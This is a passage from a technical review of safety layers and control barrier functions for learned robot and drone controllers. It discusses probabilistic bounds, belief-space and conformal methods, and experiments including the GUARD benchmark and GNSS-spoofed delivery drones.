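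Many layers calculate *h* at the expected next state, but the theorem's condition uses the expected value of *h*. With *h* = 1 − *x*² and noise of standard deviation σ in *x*, the expected value is σ² lower than *h* at the expected state, because *h* falls on both sides of the centre. Cosner and colleagues subtract this difference in the constraint.

They tested the correction on a simulated four-legged robot that walked along a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide. They estimated the size of the noise from 15 minutes of simulated walking, then ran 50 trials with each controller. The corrected layer produced fewer and smaller violations than an ordinary layer, which did better than no layer. In another simulation, a point mass had to stay inside a square while its controller pushed it towards a wall. Over 500 trials, the theoretical bound on the share of failures was far above the observed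 share, and they call the bound quite conservative.

The 2024 paper uses Freedman's inequality to obtain a bound that can be tighter. *h* no longer needs a ceiling, but the engineer has to supply two other numbers: δ, the most that *h* can fall short of its expected value in a single step, and σ, a limit on the standard deviation of *h* after one step. In the example with a 67 per cent limit, let δ be 0.1 and the ceiling be 1. The new bound is about 5 per cent if σ is 0.01 and 34 per cent if σ is 0.02. If σ is 0.05, it is 81 per cent, which is worse than the old bound.

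The bound holds for any distribution within these limits, so the engineer doesn't need to know the exact shape of the noise. But the limit δ excludes Gaussian noise in *h*, which can produce a shortfall of any size. Cosner and colleagues compared the bound with simulations of a simplified model of a two-legged robot walking around an obstacle, with 5,000 trials per setting. The bound rose smoothly with the size of the disturbance, whereas a worst-case calculation only gives the earliest step at which a violation could occur.

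Both bounds assume that the layer knows the current state. Nanayakkara and colleagues also point out that probabilistic guarantees are of limited use where people demand absolute safety.

### Constraining the whole distribution

A Kalman filter calculates an estimate of the state and how uncertain that estimate is. Together, these describe a probability distribution over states, which roboticists call a belief. A belief-space barrier function applies the barrier condition to this distribution instead of to a single estimated state.

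Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, build on a version by Vahs and colleagues that uses conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes. For the robot and its wall, the layer might consider the closest 5 per cent of the positions in its belief and require their average distance to be at least 1 metre. If the belief is Gaussian, the barrier function is

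*h* = estimated distance − 1 − 2.06 × standard deviation

The margin now grows with the standard deviation, so the layer keeps the robot further from the wall when the filter's estimate is less certain. Walia and colleagues describe this condition as equivalent to a 95 per cent probability of being safe, but it is stricter, because that probability requires only 1.64 standard deviations. In *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) built barrier functions from a wider family of such risk measures and applied them to a simulated cart balancing a pole.

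Between readings, the belief changes smoothly and the barrier condition keeps it within its limit. A new reading moves the estimate suddenly and may push the belief past that limit. The engineer can add a margin that keeps the chance of this below a chosen level, but only for each reading separately. The chance of being unsafe is also calculated for one moment at a time, so risk accumulates over a long run, as in the table.

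The original version assumes Gaussian measurement noise with the same spread in every state. Walia and colleagues allow errors that grow with the measured quantity, as when a distance sensor is off by a few per cent. Their filter gives less weight to readings with more expected noise. They report that it was both safer and less conservative than the original in simulations of a point moving to a target and a wheeled robot following a path. It can improve on both because a filter with the wrong noise model underestimates the error in some places and overestimates it in others. The engineer still has to supply the correct noise model, including the average size of any bias.

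### A margin that depends on the remaining room

Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, use both the expected value and the spread of *h* at the next step. Given all the readings so far, their layer requires

expected next *h* − β × (standard deviation of next *h*) ≥ (1 − γ) × (expected current *h*)

The factor β shrinks quickly as the estimated *h* grows. In the main test it was 3.93 at the surface of an obstacle, about 2 at a clearance of 0.1, and 0.12 at a clearance of 0.5. The layer therefore allows heavily for uncertainty close to an obstacle and very little further away. For a linear system with flat limits, finding the nearest permitted action remains a quadratic program.

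In the test, a simulated point moved through a corridor with 11 obstacles. The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.06 in each direction for the movement per step and 0.2 for position readings. Lin and Egerstedt compared their layer with two others, which they adapted to use the same filter. One constrained only the expected value of *h*, as in Cosner and colleagues' work. The other required a high probability of satisfying the barrier condition, which amounts to a constant margin of 3.93 standard deviations. Each layer ran 500 times, first with exact knowledge of which obstacle face was nearest and then with an estimate of it.

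| Constraint | Nearest face | Runs without collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value and varying margin | Known | 99.0% | 100% |
| Expected value only | Known | 69.0% | 100% |
| High probability | Known | 95.8% | 12.6% |
| Expected value and varying margin | Estimated | 95.6% | 100% |
| Expected value only | Estimated | 62.2% | 100% |
| High probability | Estimated | 75.8% | 9.6% |

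The high-probability layer was so cautious that it seldom reached the goal, yet it collided more often than the layer with the varying margin. Its constraint compares the next *h* with 90 per cent of the current one. An error in the estimated position affects both values almost equally and mostly cancels, so the margin reflects little more than movement noise. At the noise levels in this test, that margin is about 0.24 everywhere. The varying margin is about 0.46 at an obstacle's surface and 0.06 at a clearance of 0.3, so it is larger where a collision is close and smaller where the robot needs room to pass.

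The comparison shows the benefit of putting the caution in the right place, but the real benefit may be smaller. Lin and Egerstedt used the factor 3.93 in both layers, and a smaller factor might have let the high-probability layer reach the goal more often, though less safely.

Lin and Egerstedt also prove a limit on the chance of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. The limit is the risk that the estimated *h* falls below a threshold plus the risk that the estimation error exceeds that threshold. It does not depend on β, so it does not reflect the margin that made the layer safer in the simulation. The threshold must also be smaller than (1 − γ)^*K* times the initial estimate of *h*. In the corridor, with γ = 0.1 and 240 steps, this factor is about one hundred-billionth. The limit then exceeds 100 per cent, so the theorem does not support the 99 per cent safety rate. They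 checked the limit against simulated failures in a simpler system with γ = 0, where it stayed above the observed frequency, as it should.

In two further simulations, a wheeled robot stayed on the safe side of a line and a disk turned to fit through a slit, each without a violation in 500 runs. That record is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6 per cent. All these results depend on noise that averages zero and is independent over time, so they do not cover a lasting bias.

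### Calibrating the error limit from past runs

Conformal prediction replaces the assumed error distribution with recorded errors. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, apply it to a machine that measures only part of its state. They run the machine many times in a setting where the true state is available and record the largest estimation error in each run. With 500 runs and a target of 95 per cent, they take the 476th smallest of these errors as the error limit.

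This choice does not assume that the errors are normally distributed. If the next run arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it falls within the first 476 is 476/501, or just over 95 per cent. Because the method ranks the largest error of each run, the limit covers all the sampled moments of a run together, even if errors within the run depend on each other. The limit also covers any bias that was present during calibration, because that bias counts as part of the error.

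The layer then treats the result as a worst-case limit, enlarges each obstacle accordingly, and calculates the safe set by backward reachability. The theorem guarantees that the true state stays safe for the whole run with at least 95 per cent probability. It assumes that the noise and disturbances are bounded, and that the engineer has correctly bounded how fast the estimation error can grow between samples.

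The demonstration simulated a vehicle moving in a plane that measured its position, with errors of up to 0.1 in each direction, but not its velocity. Calibration gave an error limit of 0.074. In the run shown, the vehicle passed between enlarged obstacles and reached its goal. The paper reports that safety exceeded 95 per cent but doesn't give the exact rate. One setting does not fit the theorem, because it limits the error's growth to 0.0146 per second, although the allowed disturbances can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second in each direction. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the demonstration, though the mismatch makes little difference over the 0.02 seconds between samples.

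The method depends most on the assumption that future runs resemble the recorded ones. Fog or a new sensor would violate this assumption. Changing the layer can too, because a different layer leads the machine into different states. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore keep recalibrating with the new layer until the error limit stops changing.

A 95 per cent guarantee for a 5-second run gives little assurance about a working day. An hour alone contains 720 such runs. If we bound the total risk for the hour by adding up the risks of the runs, keeping it to 1 per cent allows each run a risk of at most 1 in 72,000. To certify a risk that small, conformal prediction needs at least about 72,000 calibration runs, each with a record of the true state.

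## Experiments with accurate sensing

Experiments can show whether a layer works when its model is only approximate, and how the layer changes what the policy learns. In the experiments below, the layer receives exact or nearly exact readings of the quantities in its constraints, except in one set of trials on a real robot arm, where a camera located the obstacle.

### Four simulated tasks without a violation

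Dalal and colleagues tested their layer on four tasks in a physics simulator. In two, the policy sets the velocity of a ball to move it towards a target, either along a line of length 1 or inside a unit cube. The target jumps to a new random place every 2 seconds, and an episode lasts up to 30 seconds. In the other two, the policy controls the engines of a spaceship that has to reach a fixed target, either in a corridor between two walls or in a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends at once if the ball leaves its region or the ship's bow touches a wall.

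They trained the policies with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm whose network outputs a single action for each state. One version had no protection, a second received a penalty whenever it came close to a wall, and a third had the safety layer, with its model already fitted. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, from 0.08 to 0.23. They repeated each training run with 10 random seeds, and after every training episode they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

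No evaluation episode with the safety layer ended in a violation, for any seed on any task, while a significant share of episodes with penalties did at every width. The best width differed between tasks with no clear pattern, so an engineer would have to search for it again on each new task.

The layer also sped up learning. On the ball tasks, the protected policy earned the most reward and learned fastest. On the spaceship tasks, it was the only policy that learned to reach the target, and penalties made the results worse than no protection. The ship earns 1,000 points at the target and nothing elsewhere. An unprotected ship usually hits a wall before it finds the target and has to start again. A protected ship can wander until it finds the target, and it learns from that success. Dalal and colleagues attribute the faster learning to this kind of enclosed task, so the speedup may not carry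 over to tasks where a violation doesn't end the episode.

The perfect record also depended on a margin between the layer's limits and the actual safety limits. The ball could safely be anywhere between 0 and 1 on each axis, but the layer's limits were 0.1 and 0.9, so the ball could overshoot them by a tenth of the region's width before this counted as a violation. For the spaceship, the margin was 0.05 in a corridor 1 unit wide. If the ship's engines could slow it by 0.4 units per second each second, for example, it could stop within that margin only from speeds of 0.2 units per second or less.

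The count also excludes violations during data collection. The random actions used to generate the model's training data did break constraints, and each violation ended the episode. Dalal and colleagues argue that a real plant could set a cautious limit in this phase and have a backup controller take over when the machine crosses it.

The experiments also did not test the layer against noise. The paper assumes that the current state and action determine the next state exactly, and the layer received the exact positions of the ball and the ship. Only the target's position in the ball tasks was noisy, and it affects the reward but not the constraints. For systems that behave randomly, the paper suggests using the expected value of the next signal, but this offers little protection without a margin.

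### A robot arm with 56 constraints

Pham and colleagues tested their hand-written constraints on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. Of the 56 constraints, 36 set upper and lower limits on each joint's position, speed and torque. Software generated these from the manufacturer's files. The other 20 prevented the arm from colliding with an obstacle, its surroundings or itself. For these, the team listed the pairs of objects to keep apart, such as the gripper and the forearm, and software turned the list into constraints.

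The collision rule, which the first section described in words, caps how fast the gap *d* between two objects may close once it falls below a distance *M*:

closing speed ≤ *k* × (*d* − *m*) / (*M* − *m*)

*m* is the smallest acceptable gap and *k* is the closing speed allowed at distance *M*. Suppose *k* is 0.5 metres per second, *M* is 20 centimetres and *m* is 5 centimetres. The gap may close at up to 0.5 metres per second at 20 centimetres, at up to half that speed at 12.5 centimetres, and not at all at 5 centimetres. At 2 centimetres the limit is negative, so the arm has to back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster. This limit is the control barrier condition with *h* = *d* − *m* and γ = *k*/(*M* − *m*).

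In simulation, the arm had to reach a target while avoiding a floating sphere. Pham and colleagues trained the policy with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far each update can change the policy. When the safety layer corrected an action, the policy could learn from its own proposal, the correction, or both. They trained four versions for 7,000 episodes each and recorded when the average reward reached 700.

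| Actions the arm carried out | Actions the policy learned from | Episodes to reach 700 | Time to reach 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected proposals | Proposals | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Corrected actions | Proposals | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected actions | Corrections | Never | Never |
| Corrected actions | Proposals with a penalty, then corrections | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The three versions with the layer never collided. The version without it learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle. Its episodes were shorter on average because collisions ended them early. This is partly why the second version took longer than the first despite needing fewer episodes.

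Pham and colleagues believe that learning only from corrections failed because TRPO needs actions that the current policy might have chosen. Early in training, the corrected actions were too far from the proposals. The fourth version avoids this by updating the policy twice. The first update uses the original proposal and lowers its reward according to how badly it broke the constraints. The second uses the corrected action with its full reward. No version used the penalty without the second update, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

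The team then moved the trained policies to the real arm. The policy trained without the layer reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon over, and the team stopped using it. The best protected policy reached the target and left the balloon standing. It also followed a target that a toy train carried around the balloon, although it had not trained on moving targets. When someone moved an obstacle towards the arm, the collision rule made the arm retreat.

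In the last trial, the arm learned from scratch in the real world, with a fixed target and a cake as the obstacle. It trained for six hours without active supervision and never touched the cake.

These trials show that a layer with dozens of constraints can run on real hardware while a policy is still learning. They are a weaker test of perception, because the camera tracked printed barcodes, which are much easier to locate than ordinary objects. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints depend on accurate perception and can be hard to write down, for instance when the model of the robot's movement is uncertain.

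### Why the nearest action may not be the best

A safety layer can keep a machine safe and still lead it to learn a worse policy than necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) analysed this problem for two families of learning algorithms.

The first is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state and picks the cheapest. If the cheapest action is forbidden, the layer replaces it with the nearest permitted one, but the nearest action need not be the cheapest that remains. In this report's two-dimensional example, the policy proposes (1, 1) and the layer returns (0.4, 0.2). Suppose the long-run cost of an action is

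4(*a*₁ − 1)² + (*a*₂ − 1)²

The layer's choice then costs 2.08. The cheapest permitted action is about (0.79, −0.10), which costs only 1.37.

The proposal itself may also be poor. The layer never lets the machine carry out a forbidden action, so the learner has no data on what such actions cost. It has to extrapolate, and may wrongly estimate that a forbidden action has the lowest cost.

Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the projection in Q-learning and searching directly for the permitted action with the lowest estimated cost. They prove that this gives the best safe policy if the estimates are exact for all permitted actions. The learner must also apply the constraints when it estimates future costs, or its estimates will be based on actions it can never take.

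The second family, policy gradient methods, adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps that should improve performance. The right step depends on how a change in the proposed action affects the action the machine carries out. Gros and colleagues derive a matrix that accounts for this effect. For linear constraints, the matrix keeps the part of a change that runs along the boundary of the permitted region and removes the part at right angles to it.

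In the example, the boundary runs in the direction (4, −3). Suppose the learner estimates that raising the first component of the action, a change in the direction (1, 0), would help. The matrix turns this change into (0.64, −0.48), which runs along the boundary. The part it removes, (0.36, 0.48), would have no effect because the layer would cancel it. Without the matrix, the learner's estimate of the best step would be biased. If the active constraints fix the action completely, the matrix is zero and the policy learns nothing from that state.

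### Environment or policy

The matrix gives the learner the correct step, but many unsafe proposals still lead to the same safe action. Suppose the best action in the example is (0, 0), well inside the permitted region, and the reward falls with distance from it. The policy proposes (1, 1), and the machine carries out (0.4, 0.2). Learning can move the proposal only parallel to the boundary, so the proposal moves to (0.84, 1.12), where the layer returns (0.24, 0.32). This is the point on the boundary closest to (0, 0), so moving either way along the boundary would lower the reward. To reach (0, 0), the proposal would have to cross the boundary, but a small step straight towards the boundary changes neither the action nor the reward.

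Markgraf and colleagues studied how this problem depends on where engineers place the layer in the training software. If the layer is part of the environment, the learner receives only its own proposed actions and the rewards that follow. If it is part of the policy, the learner receives the corrected actions and calculates its gradients through the projection.

In theory, the two designs can achieve the same best result. Each can produce any safe behaviour the other can, because the layer leaves permitted proposals unchanged. For some algorithms, the designs are identical even during training. One is A2C (advantage actor-critic), which samples its proposals from a distribution and estimates the value of states rather than actions. With A2C, both designs make exactly the same updates if they start from the same parameters.

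Whether the safety layer belongs to the environment or to the policy matters for algorithms that output a single action and train a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward of an action. If the layer belongs to the environment, an accurate critic assigns the same value to all proposed actions that the layer corrects to the same action, so the policy gets no gradient between them. A less accurate critic may still provide a gradient there, and this error can help the policy escape the flat region. If the layer belongs to the policy, the gradient at right angles to the boundary of the permitted region is exactly zero, however accurate the critic is. At a corner of that region, where several constraints are active, the gradient is zero in more directions.

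When the safety layer is part of the environment, researchers usually add the reward penalty for large corrections described earlier. That penalty cannot restore the missing gradient when the layer is part of the policy, so they instead add the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions directly to the training objective. This term moves proposed actions only as far as the boundary of the permitted region, and it ignores corrections that an action will cause later. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the total of all future penalties. This critic can move the policy into the interior of the region.

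They compared the designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, steadying a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows the average return for TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that outputs a single action per state. Values closer to zero are better. Each remedy has a weight, and the table uses the best of the four they tried.

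| Task | Layer in environment | With reward penalty | Layer in policy | With distance in objective | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the layer in the policy gave clearly worse results on three of the four tasks, and some training runs never converged. With a remedy, it did at least as well as the other design with a penalty, according to statistical tests. It also took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to train, because computing gradients through the projection is slow.

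The better remedy depends on where the best action lies. On the obstacle task, the shortest path passes close to the obstacles, so the best permitted action is usually on the boundary, and the simple distance term is enough. On the two balancing tasks, good performance and safety mostly require the same behavior, and the penalty critic did better.

The results varied widely between runs, and choosing the best weight after seeing them makes every remedy look better. A badly chosen weight can make performance much worse. On the pendulum task, increasing the weight of the reward penalty from 0.1 to 2 lowered the average return from −13.2 to −45.5. With A2C on the obstacle task, a penalty weight of 1 lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2 and raised the number of corrections per episode from 57 to 100, although the penalty was meant to reduce corrections.

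How often the layer corrects actions can matter as much as the return. With TD3 and no remedy, the layer in the environment corrected the quadrotor's policy about 194 times per episode. A reward penalty with a weight of 2 reduced this to 46 and slightly improved the return. The comparison did not include sensor errors, but these would probably be more dangerous with frequent corrections, because a corrected action has no margin for error.

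### Other robots and harder tasks

Independent benchmarks are a better guide to how widely a result holds, because researchers usually test their own method on tasks that suit it. Zhao and colleagues built GUARD to compare safe learning algorithms on many combinations of robots, tasks and hazards. They implemented the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues and seven other methods, all with TRPO as the underlying algorithm. In these tests, the layer did not match its perfect record from the original experiments.

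The layer worked well on robots with few moving parts, particularly a drone and an arm with three joints. On the Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors, harm increased sharply. Zhao and colleagues found that the layer earned poor rewards across all tasks and failed to learn safe behaviour in most of them. It did better on a task in which the robot had to prevent moving targets from entering a protected circle.

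The paper's assessment of layered methods is inconsistent. An early summary describes the safety layer and the related Unrolling Safety Layer as better at reducing harm than the other methods. A later comparison on four selected tests ranks the two layers last for safety, behind methods that adjust a penalty during training and methods that constrain each policy update. The detailed results for individual robots are more informative than either ranking.

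Zhao and colleagues blame the linear model, which adds up the separate effects of each component of the action. This describes a walking robot poorly, because whether a torque at the knee moves the body forwards depends on which feet are on the ground and what the other joints are doing. In the ball tasks, by contrast, the action sets the velocity of the ball, which has to stay inside its region.

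Several other differences probably contributed. The benchmark set the permitted harm to zero for every method, whereas Dalal and colleagues placed their limits some distance from the real boundary. Their signals were distances, which shrink gradually as the object approaches a wall. GUARD instead penalises a robot for entering a hazard, so the signal may give the layer little warning beforehand. Some of GUARD's hazards also chase the robot, so the signal can change even when the robot does nothing, and the layer's model does not allow for this.

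The training data differed too. Dalal and colleagues trained the layer on purely random actions, whereas GUARD trained it on data from a warm-up phase that took up the first third of training and had no safety constraints. GUARD's procedure therefore included violations before the layer took effect.

Zhao and colleagues report that their findings agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the safety layer struggled on complex robots. All the methods in GUARD date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores do not show how the layer compares with current methods. The explanation for the failures still applies to any layer that relies on a linear one-step model.

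Projection kept both small systems safe in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, where it used a verified model instead of a learned one. The failures in GUARD are therefore evidence against the learned linear model rather than against projection itself.

### What a perfect record can establish

Simulations with exact sensor readings work well for comparing designs. Researchers can train the same policy with and without a layer, repeat the runs with different seeds, and attribute the difference in reward or violations to the layer. They can also find faults that sensor noise doesn't cause, such as a model that is too simple or a policy that stops improving at the boundary.

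A count of zero violations is weaker evidence about rare failures. If a machine completes *n* independent trials without a violation, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. In simulation, the arm's episodes lasted up to 10 seconds, and it then replayed its movement backwards to return to its starting position. If the trial with the cake followed the same schedule, six hours would have been enough for about 1,000 full-length episodes. No collisions in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent. That limit applies only to one cake in one place, and the episodes were not fully independent.

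A perfect record with exact readings also does not show how much sensor error a layer would tolerate. If the layer receives the wrong position, the slack in its limits may still prevent a violation. In the ball tasks, a sensor that read 0.05 too low near the upper wall would move the layer's effective limit from 0.9 to 0.95, which is still inside the safe region. An error of more than 0.1 would move it outside. For the spaceship, an error of 0.05 would already put the limit at the wall. Momentum uses up part of the same slack, and the violation counts do not show how much was left.

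## Experiments with degraded sensing and with learned constraints

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a safety layer in simulated city airspace, with about 65 delivery drones per episode and falsified satellite positions. Their hand-written constraint made almost no difference to safety. When they used the constraint's allowance for error to correct the policy's input, close encounters fell by about 90 per cent.

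### Delivery drones with falsified positions

Each drone follows a fixed route and avoids the others only by changing its speed. Once per second, the policy slows the drone by 2.57 metres per second, holds its speed, or speeds it up by the same amount. The drones cruise at 20 metres per second, can fly at 7.5 to 36, and broadcast their positions, headings and speeds to each other. The policy is a neural network that learned to avoid traffic over millions of interactions with accurate position data. Zongo and Wei call it a near mid-air collision when two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

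Satellite positioning is unreliable in cities because buildings reflect or block the signals, and an attacker can jam or fake them. In the simulation, an attacker wants the traffic to look safer than it is. The attacker picks a false position up to 60 metres from the true one on each axis, and a false speed within 2 metres per second of the true speed. The reading is a mixture of the true and false values, so an equal mixture can be off by up to 30 metres on each axis. Zongo and Wei tested 21 mixtures, from entirely true to entirely false, and ran 100 episodes for each setting.

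Their barrier function combines distance and closing speed. For two drones a distance *r* apart that approach each other at speed *w*, it is

*h* = *r*² − 100² − α*rw*

The weight α, in seconds, sets how much the closing speed affects *h*. Suppose one drone is 150 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second. If α is 5 seconds, *h* is 5,000. If α is 10 seconds, *h* is −2,500, so the pair counts as unsafe although the drones are well outside the 100-metre limit.

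Both methods in the comparison start by estimating the most dangerous traffic that could have produced the readings. The designer assumes a maximum error, such as 42 metres on each axis, and the software shifts the two drones' estimated positions towards each other by that amount. It also adjusts their estimated speeds so that they approach each other as fast as the error limit allows.

Action filtering applies the discrete-time barrier condition to this worst case, with γ at 0.2. The software predicts *h* one second ahead for each of the three actions and keeps those for which *h* stays at or above 80 per cent of its current value. It then picks the remaining action closest to the policy's choice, or the least harmful of the three if none remains. Observation correction feeds the worst case to the policy as if it were the real traffic, and the drone takes whatever action the policy chooses,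 without any constraint.

### What the two methods achieved

Action filtering produced no statistically significant change in the number of close encounters compared with no filter, whatever error the designers assumed. Observation correction worked much better. The table shows close encounters per episode for an assumed error of 42 metres and an α of 5 seconds.

| Largest actual error on each axis | No correction | Observation correction |
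|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 21 m | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average of all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation also rose, from 250 to 375 metres.

In the first row, where the signals were accurate, correction raised close encounters from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. Over 100 episodes, that is 8 encounters instead of 2. If the two versions were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. Correction could still plausibly cause harm, because a drone that brakes for traffic that isn't close may get in the way of the drone behind it. Zongo and Wei also saw more encounters with correction than without it when they assumed an error of 60 metres and the signals were accurate.

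A designer therefore has to guess the error well. An assumed error of 6 metres gave little protection once the real error reached 15 metres. Assuming 42 metres worked across the whole range, but Zongo and Wei found that value by running the simulation at every level of falsification. They suggest 42 to 60 metres for streets between tall buildings and 24 to 30 metres for suburbs, but the right value is not known during flight.

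### Noise or a bad rule

Zongo and Wei attribute the filter's failure to its rule rather than to a lack of permitted actions, because they found that at least one action almost always satisfied the barrier condition. In their view, the barrier has a horizon of only one second, while the policy had learned manoeuvres that take many seconds to produce a benefit. An override partway through such a manoeuvre can spoil it. Observation correction leaves the manoeuvre intact and only makes the policy start it earlier.

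A hypothetical encounter using the study's settings shows how this can happen even when every position is known exactly. Two drones fly at 20 metres per second towards the point where their routes cross, with drone A 200 metres away from it and drone B 300 metres away. If neither changes speed, they will pass about 71 metres apart. If A keeps speeding up, they will stay at least about 145 metres apart.

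With α at 5 seconds, *h* is 70,000 and must be at least 56,000 one second later. Speeding up would give about 51,900, holding speed 54,800, and slowing down 57,800. The filter allows A only to slow down, because this immediately reduces the closing speed. But A has less distance to cover than B, so slowing down gives B time to catch up. The filter makes the same choice for the next two seconds. After that, no action satisfies the condition, but the filter still rates slowing down as the least harmful. If B holds its speed, the two drones pass about 59 metres apart, which is closer than if A had done nothing.

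The example also gives reason for caution about the finding that permitted actions almost always existed. Zongo and Wei measured this as a share of all decisions, and most decisions happen when no other drone is near. A rule could leave no permitted action during the few seconds of a conflict and still have a failure rate close to zero.

The disruption of learned manoeuvres is probably only part of the explanation. When the assumed error was 42 metres or less, the filter changed relatively few actions, so it often let through actions the policy had chosen from falsified data. When the assumed error was 60 metres and there was little real falsification, the filter overrode almost every action, but safety still didn't improve.

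The closing-speed weight, α, also affected the results. With α at 1 second, action filtering kept close encounters at a moderate level, but at 10 seconds they approached the level without a filter. According to the paper's text, the filter was worse than no filter at 20 seconds, but a figure caption describes the result only as close to the unfiltered level. A small weight seems to have given some protection, so the conclusion that action filtering does nothing depends partly on the chosen barrier.

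Observation correction performed about equally well with every weight, which Zongo and Wei present as a sign of robustness. This result was unavoidable, because the formulas for the corrected positions and speeds do not include α.

That calculation also has a flaw, if the software follows the published formula literally. It moves each drone by the full assumed error on each axis, even when this carries the drones past each other. Suppose the readings put two drones 150 metres apart east to west and 10 metres apart north to south. With an assumed error of 42 metres, the formula places them 99 metres apart, although they could be as close as 66 metres. Both methods use the formula, but a barrier based on closing speed may be affected more, because drones that the formula has moved past each other can appear to be flying apart.

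Sensor error caused the danger, since close encounters without a filter rose from 0.02 to 0.67 per episode as the falsification increased. But both methods received the same estimate of that error, and only one could use it well. This suggests that the rule was the main reason action filtering failed. A further test could settle the matter by giving the filter the true positions while the policy still receives the false ones. If the filter then prevented most encounters, noise would explain more of the failure. Zongo and Wei did not run this test, and their runs with accurate signals can't replace it, because the policy alone had only about two encounters in 100 episodes, which left the filter almost nothing to prevent.

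### How far the drone result extends

Several features of the experiment put action filtering at a disadvantage. Zongo and Wei added the barrier after training, so the policy never learned to work with it. The filter could choose among only three actions, whereas a layer that controls speed continuously can make much smaller corrections. They acknowledge both points. They did not compare their method with learned filters or with filters based on reachable sets. Their conclusion that correcting observations may be better for any policy with learned safety behaviour goes well beyond their evidence from one policy and one barrier.

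Observation correction relies on accurate headings, which the simulation assumes because they come from a compass and motion sensors. Zongo and Wei warn that an attacker who could falsify headings might make a head-on approach look like a crossing and so defeat the correction. They did not measure how much longer flights take when drones brake for traffic that may not be close.

If its assumptions hold, action filtering offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. The encounter counts don't measure this advantage, but a regulator may require such a guarantee. Observation correction can't offer one, because it relies on the policy to react sensibly to a traffic picture that may never have appeared in its training. Besides the usual conditions, the guarantee here depends on the other drone's behavior. The filter's prediction for the next second assumes that the other drone holds its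 speed, but that drone runs the same policy and may speed up.

### Learning the constraint from failures

An obvious alternative to a hand-written constraint is a learned one. Zongo and Wei cite earlier work in which a barrier and a policy trained together kept several machines apart, but they point out that these methods assume accurate positions.

Many learned constraints are safety critics, networks that estimate how likely or how serious future harm is after a state or action. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, trained one policy to pursue the task and a second to edit the first one's actions. The editor learns from a critic that adds up expected future violations, so it can change an action long before the danger arrives, whereas the linear model of Dalal and colleagues predicts only the next step.

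The editor measures nearness by task reward. It is penalized for the expected reward an edit gives up, but not if the edited action is at least as good for the task as the original. For two drones' speeds or two steering angles, this could rank corrections very differently from straight-line distance. On simulated driving and navigation tasks with many obstacles, the method reduced violations to as few as one in 2,000 steps. At that rate, a robot that takes ten steps per second would still break its limit about 18 times an hour. The editor also has to learn from violations, so Yu and colleagues recommend it for training in simulators or where protection from damage is available.

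A more recent critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will fall. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, observe that a robot often falls several steps after the mistake that caused the fall, such as a scuffed foot. They therefore record many simulated runs, label each moment by whether the robot fell within a fixed number of steps afterwards, and train the critic to predict that label. Falls become rare as the policy improves, so the software stores unsafe moments separately and fills 80 per cent of each training batch with them.

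Five networks with different starting values make the prediction, and the layer uses the average of the most pessimistic 40 per cent. It then corrects the action with a version of the short projection formula. Write *g* for the sensitivity of the safety score to each component of the action, and call the amount by which the proposal falls short of the required score the shortfall. The corrected action is

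*a* = *p* + *g* × shortfall / (|*g*|² + σ²/ρ)

σ measures how much the five networks disagree, and ρ is a fixed penalty of 1,000 for falling short. The extra term matters mostly when *g* is close to zero, where the ordinary formula produces very large corrections. If |*g*| is 0.01 and σ is 0.3, the term nearly halves the correction. But it also makes the layer correct less when the networks disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. The pessimistic average has the opposite effect.

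In simulation, the robot fell less often with this layer than with a barrier network that looked only one step ahead, and both did better than a policy without a layer. The tests added random errors to the actions, pushed the robot, or placed it on uneven ground after training on flat ground. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and intervened too often. The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, so it is unclear which horizon the main results used.

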